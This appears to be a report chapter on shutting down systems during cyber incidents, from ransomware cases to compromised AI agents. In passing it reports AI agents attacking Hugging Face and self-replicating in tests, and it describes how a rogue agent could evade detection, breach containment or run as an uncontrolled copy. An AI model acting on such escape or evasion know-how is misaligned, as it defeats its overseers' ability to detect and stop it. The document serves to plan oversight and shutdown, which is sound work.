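The same criminal group appears to have attacked two British retailers, Marks and Spencer (M&S) and Co-op, in April 2025. The attackers used ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the criminals can demand money for the key. They encrypted servers at M&S, and the abstract of *Scattered Spider and DragonForce Collaborate* (2025) estimates the lost sales at £40 million a week. M&S took no online orders for more than six weeks. Co-op disconnected its network before the attackers could encrypt anything.

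In the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Rob Elsey, who runs Co-op's technology, told members of parliament how the company responded to an attack. The attackers impersonated an employee and answered enough security questions to have the employee's account reset. About an hour later, on Friday 25 April, they began to misuse it, and an automatic alert reached Elsey's team within minutes. For the next 12 to 24 hours the team locked one account after another. On Sunday it restricted remote access to the company's systems.

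That did not remove the intruders' software. On the Thursday, six days after the first alert, a program inside the network tried to contact the attackers' website, probably to fetch the ransomware. Co-op's defences blocked the address because it was on a list of hostile sites. But the zone was making about 4,000 website contacts a minute, and Elsey could not be sure the list was complete, so his team stopped all communication in the zone. They then found that the intrusion had reached the main controllers, and kept communication off for about a week while they rebuilt roughly 40 of them. Service returned after around two weeks.

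The BBC's *'They yanked their own plug'* reports the attackers' complaint that Co-op had disconnected its own systems. They also claimed to have been inside the network long before anyone noticed, which contradicts Elsey's account of an alert about an hour after the account reset. The attackers had reason to exaggerate their skill, and Co-op had reason to stress its speed. But the spread to the controllers shows that the first week's measures had missed something.

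Co-op isolated its network in time to prevent encryption but not data theft. ThaiCERT's *Cyberattack on Co-op Causes Over $275 Million in Losses* (2025) reports that the attackers copied the data of up to 6.5 million members and that Co-op lost about £206 million in revenue. Copying data takes an intruder less time than preparing to encrypt a network, and disconnecting later does not undo it.

Co-op could tolerate disconnecting because the block covered only part of its business. Its online shop and store systems were in other zones, and its payment systems had no network connection to the rest. All its shops stayed open, although ordering from suppliers became manual and some shelves emptied. The legal services business suffered more because its staff logged in through the systems that Elsey's team had locked down.

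*UK Supermarket Avoided Ransomware Because ‘They Yanked Their Own Plug,’ Hackers Say* (Jackson, 2025) gives Co-op's early disconnection as the likely reason it recovered faster than M&S. This is plausible, but the companies are hard to compare because M&S depended more on online clothing sales, and its attackers may have had more time inside its network before anyone noticed them.

### Disconnecting before an attack: PHP in October 2026

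Organisations can isolate their systems more easily when they are warned before an attacker gets in. In October 2026, organisations around the world took websites offline because of two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, by one estimate. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Researchers had found them with the help of AI models, and the PHP Foundation had known of a working attack since 11 August, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026).

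Details of the PHP vulnerability leaked on social media on Tuesday 20 October, before the planned announcement. The fixes came out the next day at 14:00 UTC, as scheduled (Tsai, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Security agencies in several countries told organisations that could not install them quickly to consider going offline. Sites that became unavailable included the Finnish government's public web services, the Dutch cybersecurity agency and the pages of several BBC programmes, though the BBC had not confirmed that PHP was the reason (Graphic Online, 2026, *Websites taken down worldwide as critical cyber-security update issued*). In Britain, 32 government services went down, mostly as a precaution (Dowling, 2026, *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*).

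Once a fix is published, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Attack code for the PHP flaw appeared within hours, and any organisation that needed longer than that to install the update was safer offline until it had done so. Three months earlier, attackers had begun to exploit a flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites, about 90 minutes after its developers published the fix, as UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) describes.

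Many operators needed longer. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the corrected version and how to check that it was installed. Some administrators tried the narrower measure of disabling file uploads, which the attack appeared to need, but a PHP developer warned that only the update would work.

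The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took many supporting services offline while it updated its systems. EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026) reports that Wikimedia's status page marked the work complete at 00:30 UTC on 22 October, ten and a half hours after the scheduled release of the fixes. Volunteers' tools took longer to restore. *Pretty Hefty Price*, by the tool developer Manske (2026), recounts that Wikimedia switched off every tool on its hosting service Toolforge, including those that did not use PHP, and restored the ones without PHP first. Tools written for old versions of PHP could not return until someone had updated them.

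In March 2026, malicious code that copied itself through users' personal scripts ran on Wikimedia's sites for 23 minutes. Wikimedia made its projects read-only before it had a full diagnosis, according to VPNCentral's *Wikipedia briefly locked editing after malicious JavaScript worm vandalized Meta-Wiki*. People could still read Wikipedia while engineers removed the code. By then, the code had altered about 3,996 pages and the scripts of around 85 users, according to MalwareTips' *Wikipedia hit by self-propagating JavaScript worm that vandalized pages*.

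It is hard to say how much the October shutdowns prevented. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. On 28 October, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported 24 compromised firewalls in four countries and a breach of a network linked to the US government. No wave of mass hacking followed. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, attributes this to months of quiet work to get fixes to the largest web hosts before the announcement, and to luck, because the flaws were difficult to exploit. Both would also have protected sites that stayed online.

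In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The low number of known break-ins does not settle the question, because operators had to decide without knowing how hard the flaws were to exploit. By a rough calculation, if a break-in would cause two weeks (336 hours) of disruption, as at Co-op, going offline for ten hours is worthwhile when it removes a risk of more than 10/336, or about 3%. This assumes that an hour of planned outage is as harmful as an hour of unplanned disruption. The threshold should be lower for a site holding personal data, because a break-in also means theft, and it might be much higher for an emergency service.

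### What decided the outcome

| Incident | First warning | Time to isolate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL Slammer, 2003 | After the worm had begun to spread | Too slow to matter | 90% of vulnerable machines infected within 10 minutes |
| Maersk, 2017 | Computers already failing | More than 2 hours, or 6 to 8 | At least 45,000 PCs reinstalled |
| Co-op, 2025 | Minutes after the first misuse | About 2 days for remote access, 6 for the affected zone | No encryption, but data stolen |
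| Wikimedia, March 2026 | Soon after the code began to run | Within about 23 minutes | About 4,000 pages altered |
| PHP, October 2026 | Leak a day before the fixes | Hours, for those that went offline | Few known break-ins |

Maersk disconnected its global network in hours but lost most of its computers, while Co-op took six days to close the affected zone and lost none to encryption. Much of the difference comes from how the attackers operated. NotPetya, which hit Maersk, spread automatically, whereas Co-op's intruders had to explore the network and prepare the final step manually.

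Banks had the authority to order Maersk's shutdown without asking, and he briefed the chief executive afterwards. But the network had few internal boundaries to close, so the order had to reach every office and machine separately, and the worm spread faster than the order did. According to the Wired account, some of Maersk's own IT staff had warned the year before that poor segmentation could let malware spread from one part of the network to the rest.

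Co-op had early detection, clear authority and segmentation, so its case alone can't show which mattered most. Its leadership had rehearsed this type of attack, and a forensic firm was already under contract. Dominic Kendal-Ward, the company's general counsel, told the committee that the most useful part of the preparation was agreeing how to make decisions under pressure, since nobody can predict which systems an attack will hit. Early detection gave the team its six days, and segmentation let it block a whole zone on suspicion without closing the shops.

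Segmentation seems to have been more valuable than detection or the authority to disconnect. It limits an attack during the hours before anyone notices, and it makes the decision to disconnect easier because less of the business has to stop. It does little good without detection, since an intruder who has weeks can get through the boundaries one by one. Authority matters most when an attack takes minutes or hours. Slammer spread too fast for even an immediate order to help, so only measures already in place could have limited it.

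### How far malware is a guide to AI agents

The Slammer worm was 404 bytes long and fitted into a single network packet, according to the slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, by Weaver, Staniford and colleagues. The terabyte of AI model weights in the earlier example is about 2.5 billion times as large. Copying it takes 2 hours and 13 minutes at one gigabit per second, or about 13 minutes at ten. The copy then needs a machine that can run it, typically a server with eight high-end accelerator chips. Most of the database servers that Slammer infected fell far short of that, as do most ordinary computers today.

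If every new copy had to send out the next one over a gigabit connection, the doubling time could not fall below those 2 hours and 13 minutes. A response that took two hours would end the spread before the first copy arrived. A smaller model of 50 gigabytes would transfer in 6 minutes and 40 seconds, fast enough for an hour's delay to make a great difference.

An agent can spread without copying its weights. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used models that stayed on OpenAI's servers, and they left only small scripts and stolen credentials elsewhere. Such footholds can multiply almost as fast as ordinary malware. Stopping the model cuts off its control of them, but scripts that are already running can continue, and any other agent that finds the credentials can carry on the attack. Responders therefore have to contain these footholds as well as any copies of the model, which spread more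 slowly.

Slammer also had only one method of attack, so a single rule blocked it everywhere. It could infect only machines with the flaw, which is why the pool in the formula has a fixed size. An agent that meets a blocked port can look for another way in, and each new flaw it finds adds machines to the pool. The security firm Wiz, which found both PHP flaws, wrote that AI models let it adapt working attacks to several applications within hours. The doubling time would not stay constant either. An agent might stop spreading for days to avoid notice, whereas Slammer's flood of traffic made it obvious.

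Co-op's intruders are a better model for this kind of attack than any worm. They talked their way past a security check, used real accounts, changed their approach when the company locked them out, and left software behind to use later. An agent could do all of this without slowing down at night or on weekends. Co-op had six days between the first alert and the attempt to fetch ransomware. An agent might cut that to hours, judging by how quickly the agents moved through Hugging Face's systems.

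Segmentation should hold up better than a blocklist against an attacker that keeps changing its methods, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. But firewalls are computers with flaws of their own, as the 24 compromised in October showed, and an agent skilled at finding such flaws could open the boundary meant to contain it. The most important systems are safer with no connection at all, as with Co-op's payment systems, than with a rule that blocks connections.

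## What shutting systems down has cost the people who relied on them

Co-op kept its shops open while part of its network was off. Other organisations have had to stop far more of their work to contain an attack, and much of the harm fell on their customers, patients and suppliers.

How much of that harm the shutdown caused depends on what would have happened if everything had stayed on. Systems the attackers had already encrypted would have been unusable either way. A shutdown also takes healthy systems offline until someone has checked them. It prevents some damage too, but nobody can observe that damage afterwards. Most of the cases below therefore allow only a partial answer.

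### Colonial Pipeline in 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from refineries on the US Gulf Coast as far as New York Harbor, and supplies nearly half the East Coast's fuel. On Friday 7 May 2021, ransomware encrypted computers in its office network. Joseph Blount told a congressional committee that an employee found the ransom note just before 05:00 (*Testimony of Joseph Blount, President and Chief Executive Officer*, 2021). A supervisor in the control centre ordered a halt. Staff began closing the pipeline at about 05:55, and all 5,500 miles had stopped by 06:10.

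A separate network controls the pipeline. Colonial did not know where the attack had started or how far it reached, so it stopped the flow of fuel to keep the malware from spreading to that network. According to Blount, this worked. The pipeline could still pump fuel, so the shortages that followed came almost entirely from the shutdown. If the malware had reached the controls, the stoppage might have been longer and more dangerous.

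Colonial began restarting all its lines on the evening of Wednesday 12 May, about five and a half days after stopping them. At the pipeline's usual 2.5 million barrels a day, the shutdown delayed nearly 14 million barrels. Argus Media's *Colonial Pipeline acted quickly after hack* (2021) reports shortages and higher prices across the eastern United States. Drivers made the shortages worse by panic-buying, a reaction that anyone planning to shut down an essential service has to expect.

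Within hours, staff were running some local lines by hand. The rest stayed shut while Colonial scanned its systems for malware and inspected the pipeline. According to KTVZ's *Colonial Pipeline CEO defends his handling of ransomware attack*, Blount acknowledged that the company had no dedicated ransomware plan and would have needed days to assess the damage even with its backups. Colonial paid a $4.4 million ransom, most of which the US Justice Department later recovered.

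### Ireland's health service in 2021

A week later, at about 01:00 on Friday 14 May, criminals launched the Conti ransomware against the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs public health care in Ireland. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE commissioned, describes what followed. The first hospital reported failing systems at 02:50. On a call that began at 05:10, technical staff decided to cut every internal and external connection of the national health network, and by 10:00 the HSE was switching off all its systems.

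HSE managers told PwC that the attackers had encrypted 80% of the HSE's computing environment. Most of what the HSE switched off was therefore already unusable, but the shutdown also affected hospitals that the ransomware had not reached. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, found that several independently run hospitals still had working local systems and had problems mainly because the HSE had removed their access to national ones.

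Emergency care continued, but 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled some services on the first morning. Five centres stopped radiotherapy. Hospitals could not open the treatment plans of cancer patients partway through a course, and some used private clinics to take new scans. X-ray machines still worked, but staff could not see a patient's earlier images or send new ones to another hospital. Email and networked phones were down too. One hospital could identify its appointments only from the letters patients brought. A surgeon rang a family doctor to ask about a patient who had already had the operation.

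Nobody has measured the total harm to patients. PwC found too little data to do so, partly because of a backlog of paper records and partly because the Covid-19 pandemic was disrupting the same services. The financial figures are also incomplete. The Comptroller and Auditor General reports that the HSE spent €51 million responding to the attack in 2021, which includes new equipment but leaves out the independent hospitals' costs and the staff time spent restoring services.

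The attackers released a decryption key on 20 May, which made recovery much faster than it would have been from backup tapes. Even so, the HSE had decrypted only 47% of its servers a month after the attack. By 21 September it had recovered 1,075 of its 1,087 applications.

Two connected organisations needed only much narrower measures because they acted before the encryption started. Beaumont Hospital in Dublin noticed the intruders on 12 May, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and changed its firewall rules. It put its extra costs at €512,000. The Department of Health installed new security software on 13 May, then closed some services and went without email for six days. Neither suffered widespread encryption. Beaumont had also alerted the HSE, whose staff wrongly concluded that the suspicious activity came from the hospital. By the 05:10 call on 14 May, the HSE could no longer contain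 the attack by changing passwords.

### Change Healthcare in 2024

Change Healthcare, part of the US insurance group UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between insurers, hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. On 21 February 2024, attackers encrypted its systems, nine days after entering with stolen credentials. Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, told Congress that the company immediately cut its connections to Change's data centres because it did not know how the attackers had got in.

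Change's systems were infected, unlike Colonial's pipeline, so its customers would have lost most of the service even without the disconnection. The disconnection mainly protected UnitedHealth's other businesses, and Witty said the ransomware did not spread to them. Hospitals also cut links from their side. The American Hospital Association advised them to consider disconnecting from Optum, the UnitedHealth division that contains Change, until someone independent had judged it safe. Some hospitals may have cut off services that still worked.

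Pharmacies could not check what a patient's insurance would cover, and some patients had to pay the full price or leave without their medicine. Hospitals and doctors kept treating people but could not send bills. When the association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported direct effects on patient care. UnitedHealth lent or advanced more than $6.5 billion to keep providers solvent. It put its own costs for 2024 at about $3.1 billion, which excludes what hospitals and doctors lost.

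Most pharmacy services returned in about two weeks, and the main payment and claims systems returned after nearly four weeks, but some products took until November. Customers could switch to a competitor, but many first had to register the new connection with each insurer. That paperwork took weeks, so switching did not help small practices that had to pay their staff within days.

### Jaguar Land Rover in 2025

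Early on Monday 1 September 2025, staff at the Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) car plant in Halewood, near Liverpool, received an email telling them not to come to work, according to The Record's *Jaguar Land Rover ‘severely disrupted’ by cybersecurity incident*. The next day, JLR announced in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) that it had responded to an attack by "proactively shutting down our systems". It has not published the hour it discovered the intrusion, so the speed of its decision is unknown.

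Jaguar Land Rover's production in Britain stopped for about five weeks. Its British factories normally build around 1,000 cars a day (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*), so the lost production was roughly 25,000 cars, assuming a five-day week. The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reports that full recovery was not expected until January 2026.

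The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), an independent British body that grades cyber incidents, estimated that the Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) outage cost the British economy £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Nearly all of the loss was from lost car and parts production. The modelled figure depends heavily on when JLR returned to normal output. Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* reports that financial analysts had put the losses at about £50 million a week, or £250 million over five weeks. The centre's estimate is more than seven times as high, partly because it includes suppliers, dealers and the slow recovery.

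Suppliers lost money because JLR stopped ordering parts and fell behind on paying for those it had already received. On 25 September, before restarting any production lines, JLR reported that it had restored more of its invoicing capacity and was working through the backlog of payments. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help keep suppliers in business.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the shutdown. The Cyber Monitoring Centre warned that its estimate might be too low if the attack had significantly affected the factories' control systems, which suggests that it did not assume such damage. But InternetUA's *Найдорожча кібератака в історії Британії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the attackers had also encrypted data. Some systems would therefore have been down even without the shutdown.

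The same investigation found that the attackers never demanded money. The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026) reports that investigators now suspect Russian hackers. British officials lean towards the view that the attackers wanted to cause economic damage. If so, the precautionary shutdown helped them do it. A hostile AI agent could likewise get operators to shut down a healthy system by planting signs of an intrusion in it.

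### Norsk Hydro in 2019

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, had a plan for working without its network. When ransomware struck on the night of 18–19 March 2019, the company isolated its plants and switched them to manual operation as far as possible. The attack affected about 22,000 computers at 170 sites. Hydro refused to pay the ransom.

Hydro's smelters kept running close to normal. The division that presses aluminium into finished shapes dropped to about half its usual output, then recovered to 70–80% within about a week, although its building products unit remained almost at a standstill. Staff worked from printed orders, and at some plants retired employees came back to show them the old procedures. The company estimated its losses for the first half of 2019 at 550 to 650 million kroner, or around $70 million.

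Working manually limited the loss, but Hydro was also better placed to do it than JLR. The metal in an aluminium smelter solidifies if the power stays off for more than a few hours, so smelter operators have a strong reason to be able to run without their office computers. A car factory needs thousands of parts to arrive in the right order, and paper lists are a poor substitute for the software that arranges this. Even at Hydro, manual work did not replace everything, and the company had to postpone its quarterly results by about five weeks.

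### How much of the harm came from the shutdown

| Case | Time from discovery to shutdown | Were the stopped systems infected? | Time until service returned | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline | About 70 minutes | Offices yes, pipeline controls apparently not | 5.5 days | No reliable total |
| Irish health service | 2 hours 20 minutes to the decision | About 80% encrypted | More than 4 months | €51 million in 2021, incomplete |
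| Change Healthcare | Same day | Yes | 2 to 4 weeks for main services, 9 months for the last | $3.1 billion to UnitedHealth |
| Jaguar Land Rover | Not published | Partly | About 5 weeks until production restarted | £1.9 billion to the British economy |
| Norsk Hydro | Same night | Partly | Days to weeks for most production | $70 million in six months |

The losses are measured in different ways, so they cannot be used to rank the shutdowns by harm. Colonial's shutdown is the only one that clearly caused most of the disruption. At Change Healthcare, the attack had already disabled the service. At JLR and the Irish health service, the attack and the shutdown both contributed, but nobody has established how much each did.

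An AI shutdown could resemble Colonial's more than the others. Ransomware disables the service it attacks, so the victim loses little by disconnecting. A hijacked model may keep answering customers normally while it steals data. Stopping it would take away a working service, so users would have good reason to blame the operator.

### Why restarting takes so long

Colonial took 15 minutes to close its pipeline and more than five days to begin reopening all of it. To restart a system, an operator has to know how its parts depend on one another, which isn't necessary for shutting it down. A hospital's appointment system, for instance, may need a database, which needs a login directory, which needs the service that lets computers find one another on the network. If staff start the appointment system first, it fails, and they may spend hours looking for the fault in the wrong place.

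Many organisations have no complete list of their systems, let alone of the connections between them. After the Daejeon data centre fire in 2025, South Korean officials had to raise their count of affected government systems from 647 to 709. The Irish health service had no list of which clinical systems to restore first. Its staff drew one up in the days after the attack, then reordered it once clinicians explained what they needed. They restored the login directory within days because almost everything else depended on it. Maersk's one surviving copy of its own directory, in Ghana, was so valuable for the same reason.

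Responders must then avoid letting the intruders back in. In Ireland, the security firm Mandiant checked each hospital where the attackers had been active before allowing it to rejoin the network. These hospitals returned in three stages, first with internal systems only, then with limited internet use, and finally with normal access. The process ran from mid-May to 10 September. Gruetzemacher recommends a similar intermediate stage for AI, a "safe mode" in which systems run under restrictions while engineers look for remaining threats. An agent could first answer questions without tools, then regain read access to a few databases, and finally regain the ability to make changes.

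Work also piles up during an outage, so users may still be catching up long after the service returns. Irish staff had to enter weeks of handwritten notes into the restored systems, and the HSE reported that some data was permanently lost.

### Fallbacks when an AI service stops

Organisations that rely on one AI model are in a similar position to Change Healthcare's customers, because a shutdown at a single company can stop their work. Kill-switch bills are before the US Congress, and McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that such a switch could disrupt daily operations around the world and urges organisations to plan for it.

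The simplest fallback is an older model from the same developer. Customers keep their contract and change little in their software, which helps if only the newest model is faulty. But if attackers have taken over the developer's servers or accounts, the older model is probably affected too. It may also have learned the same behaviour as the newer one. In July, OpenAI shut down its research model and related models together.

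A second provider protects against trouble at the first if the customer has prepared for the switch. Instructions written for one model often give different results with another. A hospital must also settle beforehand whether it may send patient records to the new company, and a bank may need to test the new model before using it to approve payments. Two providers that rent servers from the same cloud company can still fail together.

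Organisations can also run an openly released model on their own hardware, as Hugging Face did when commercial models refused to analyse its attack logs. No developer can switch that copy off. But the organisation has to own or reserve the chips, keep staff who can run them, and accept a somewhat weaker model. If the emergency concerns that model, the organisation has to stop it without a developer's help.

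Fallbacks that depend on other providers become much weaker when several models stop at once. Suppose three companies handle all AI requests, with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, and each normally uses 80% of its capacity. If the largest stops, the other two have spare capacity for 15% of total demand, less than half of the 40% displaced. If the two largest stop, 75% of demand is displaced and the third company can take on only about 6%, so it would have to turn away eleven of every twelve displaced requests. The spare capacity goes to customers whose contracts reserve it, so a hospital that relies on finding a new provider during the emergency may find none.

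Manual work does not depend on any provider, but it is slow. Suppose a bank uses a model to review 10,000 suspicious payments a day. Its 25 reviewers need six minutes per payment, so they can check 2,000 in an eight-hour day. A five-day outage leaves 40,000 payments unchecked. If the restored model can handle 12,000 a day while 10,000 new ones keep arriving, the backlog takes another 20 days to clear. Customers will not wait that long for their money, so the bank has to decide beforehand which payments to release unchecked and which to hold. A cruder program with fixed rules, such as a limit on the amount, could make that choice automatically.

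Hospitals can usually fall back on their own staff to write notes and read scans, if they still employ enough people who know how. PwC found that the Irish services that still used paper records were arguably the best equipped to keep going. It took this as a sign of how much modernisation the health service still needed, and did not recommend staying on paper. To work through a shutdown, staff need printed forms, current contact lists and recent copies of the most important records, and they need to have practised using them.

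Except in a security emergency, software teams can generally tolerate a few days without AI coding tools, though they miss deadlines. If a team depends on agents to find and repair flaws, and those agents stop during an attack, the team loses its fastest means of repair when it most needs it. Such teams have a good case for keeping their own model ready.

Choosing a replacement in advance is also worthwhile because a shutdown can last much longer than an ordinary outage. Anthropic's customers lost access to its two most advanced models from 12 June to 1 July 2026 because of a US order.

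### Does the expected harm delay a shutdown?

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will hesitate to order the most severe measures if they expect catastrophic side effects. Preparing society for those effects would therefore make the measures more likely to be used in time. He is writing about national emergencies and lists food and medicine supplies as priorities, but the reasoning also applies to a single company.

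Suppose a compromised agent would do as much harm as 20 days without the service, and a four-day shutdown would prevent all of it. Stopping the agent is worthwhile if the chance that it is compromised exceeds 4/20, or 20%. If a tested fallback reduces the harm of the shutdown to the equivalent of one day without the service, the threshold drops to 5%. Since evidence usually accumulates over hours or days, staff would reach the lower threshold sooner, but they would also stop the service more often when the agent was not compromised. In this example, the total harm from shutdowns still falls as long as shutdowns become less than four times as frequent.

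These cases only partly support this argument. Colonial stopped nearly half of the East Coast's fuel supply in about 70 minutes, although it had no ransomware plan and the consequences were easy to foresee. The Irish health service decided to disconnect its hospitals 2 hours and 20 minutes after the first report. OpenAI let its tests continue on 27 June 2026, although a pause would have inconvenienced no customers. The difference was how obvious the attack was. Colonial's staff had a ransom note and Irish hospital staff could see their systems failing, while OpenAI's responders had unusual traffic from models that were supposed to behave like hackers.

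The harm people expect from a shutdown probably affects their decision most when the evidence is ambiguous, because doubt gives them a respectable reason to wait. The early signs of a compromised AI deployment are likely to be ambiguous.

Gruetzemacher also proposes that the threshold for a severe measure should roughly match the damage the measure itself would cause. This keeps the response in proportion, but it is risky if leaders apply it to damage that has already occurred, because by the time an attack had done as much damage as a shutdown would, much of the damage the shutdown could have prevented would already have happened. Leaders can avoid this problem by comparing the damage from a shutdown with the further damage it is likely to prevent, but that requires a forecast that responders may not trust.

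Giving staff the authority to stop work also seems to help. Everyone at Colonial, from the chief executive to the field operators, may halt work that looks unsafe, so the control centre did not have to wait for Blount's approval. Such a rule is easier to accept where people have practised coping with the consequences. The Irish health service had planned for pandemics, storms and accidents, but had always assumed that its computers would keep working. Its maternity hospitals had prepared for short outages of their electronic records but had to manage a long one.

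A useful rehearsal would therefore keep the real service off until the easy workarounds run out. A hospital could run one department for a full day without its AI tools, count the patients it saw and record which tasks staff could no longer do by hand. Customers need this practice as much as the operator does. JLR's suppliers had no say in when it switched off its systems, and those with enough cash to last five weeks were better placed than those that needed the next payment.

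## Copies running on computers the developer does not control

A developer can stop its own model by shutting down the servers that run it. OpenAI did this in July 2026, although it overlooked one checkpoint for several days. A copy on someone else's computers keeps running after the developer's servers stop. Defenders then have to find the machines running it and persuade or compel their owners to act.

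### How a model leaves its developer's control

A developer may not know that someone has stolen its weights, because a careful thief could spread the transfer over weeks to hide it among ordinary traffic. If the developer finds out, it can warn cloud companies and go to the police.

Developers also license weights to customers who run the model on their own hardware. The contract may let the developer end the licence, but the customer's staff still have to turn the machines off. In Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case, the hacking firm's licence gave the developer no control. A developer can keep some control by delivering the weights encrypted and releasing the key only to chips that prove their identity. It can then withhold the key when the machine next restarts, but the copy keeps running until then. A customer who breaks the chip's protection can also keep the decrypted weights.

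Developers have the least influence over copies of a model when they have openly released its weights. The French company Mistral released the weights of its one-trillion-parameter model Mistral Large 4 in late October 2026, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Mistral advertises that customers can host the model themselves and adapt it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro a few days later, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. Both companies published the weights on Hugging Face. If Hugging Face deleted the files, new downloads from its site would stop, but everyone who already had a copy would keep it. Other companies also publish compressed versions. For example, Unsloth, which makes software for running models locally, offers Mistral Large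 4 in ten sizes.

An open model's safeguards are stored in its weights, along with its abilities. Mistral found that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests on average, but anyone with the weights can train it to refuse far fewer. A company that hosts a model can also filter requests and close accounts, but it can't do either for a copy on someone else's server.

The best open models are close to the commercial ones in ability. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index when it launched in October, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58 (Simon Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). An attacker who wants a capable model outside any developer's control can therefore download one and has less need to steal one.

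### The hardware a copy needs

A model runs quickly only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that run it. The size of the weights is:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers often store each parameter in 8 or 16 bits. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits shrinks the file but makes the model somewhat less accurate. A trillion parameters at 4 bits each take 10^12 × 4 / 8 = 5 × 10^11 bytes, or 0.5 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, according to ApX, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. The weights fill less than half of that, leaving the rest for working memory, which grows with the length of the text and the number of tasks the model handles at once.

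Real files are somewhat larger because engineers leave the most sensitive parts at higher precision. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4* lists the 4-bit version at 605 gigabytes and recommends 630 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro is bigger, with 2.8 trillion parameters that take at least 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has the same number of parameters. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the K3 download as 1.56 terabytes. A model this size needs two such servers unless someone compresses it further, and QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* is a compressed version of K3 that fits on one.

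| Model | Size of the weights | Fits in one server with eight H200s? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, 8 bits | 1,115 GB | No, it needs about 1,200 GB with working memory |
| Mistral Large 4, 4 bits | 605 GB | Yes |
| Mistral Large 4, smallest version | 233 GB | Yes, and in a desktop computer with 256 GB |
| Kimi K3, 4 bits | About 1,560 GB | No, it needs two |
| Kimi K3, 2.5 bits | At least 875 GB | Yes |

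Compression makes a model less exact. Unsloth found that the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 chose the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original 97.8% of the time, and the smallest version did so 90.6% of the time. Many of the differences are harmless, such as a synonym, but an agent that works for hours has more chances to go wrong.

Memory also limits speed, because the chips have to read the active weights again for every token:

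maximum tokens per second = memory speed / bytes read per token

Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion of its parameters for each token, which means reading 26 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Eight H200s can together read about 38,400 gigabytes a second, so they can generate at most just under 1,500 tokens a second for a single task. The smallest version of the model reads roughly 12 gigabytes per token, so a fast desktop that reads about 800 gigabytes a second can generate at most about 66 tokens a second. Actual speeds are well below these limits, but even 20 tokens a second is faster than a person types.

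The desktop's main disadvantage is that it can run only a few agents at once, whereas a server can process requests from many together. Serving the public takes far more hardware than running a few agents. According to Thunder Compute's *Kimi K3*, Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for serving that model at scale. An attacker running a handful of agents could manage with eight or sixteen.

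### Finding the copies

Many machines could hold such a copy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company had sold about 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and 6 million of its successor, Blackwell. He counted each Blackwell GPU as two chips because it contains two pieces of silicon, so the total is about 7 million GPUs, enough for 875,000 eight-GPU servers. Nvidia has sold many more since.

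Electricity use will not reveal which server is running a copy. A server with eight H200 GPUs draws up to about 10 kilowatts, one ten-thousandth of the load of a 100-megawatt data centre, and it draws about the same power whichever model it runs. The data centre's owner usually knows which customer rents the server but not what the customer does with it.

Payments are easier to trace. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, eight rented accelerators cost $576 a day, or about $210,000 a year, and someone has to pay that through an account with a name and a payment method. An agent could use a hijacked cloud account instead, but the account's real owner would eventually see the bill. Buying a server avoids the rental payments but requires a delivery address and someone to plug the machine in.

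A copy also has to connect to other computers to do harm, and these connections leave network addresses in its victims' logs. Investigators can follow an address to a cloud company and then to a customer, unless the traffic passes through other hijacked machines. Defenders will usually find a copy only after it has acted, because a copy that does nothing leaves almost no trace.

In controlled tests, AI systems have copied themselves to other computers and started the copies running. An agent that takes a trillion-parameter model with it cannot do this on most devices, because they lack the memory. Colgan and colleagues write that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device, which is too strong for an agent of that size. Their claim is closer to the truth for agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, which left only small scripts and stolen credentials on other machines.

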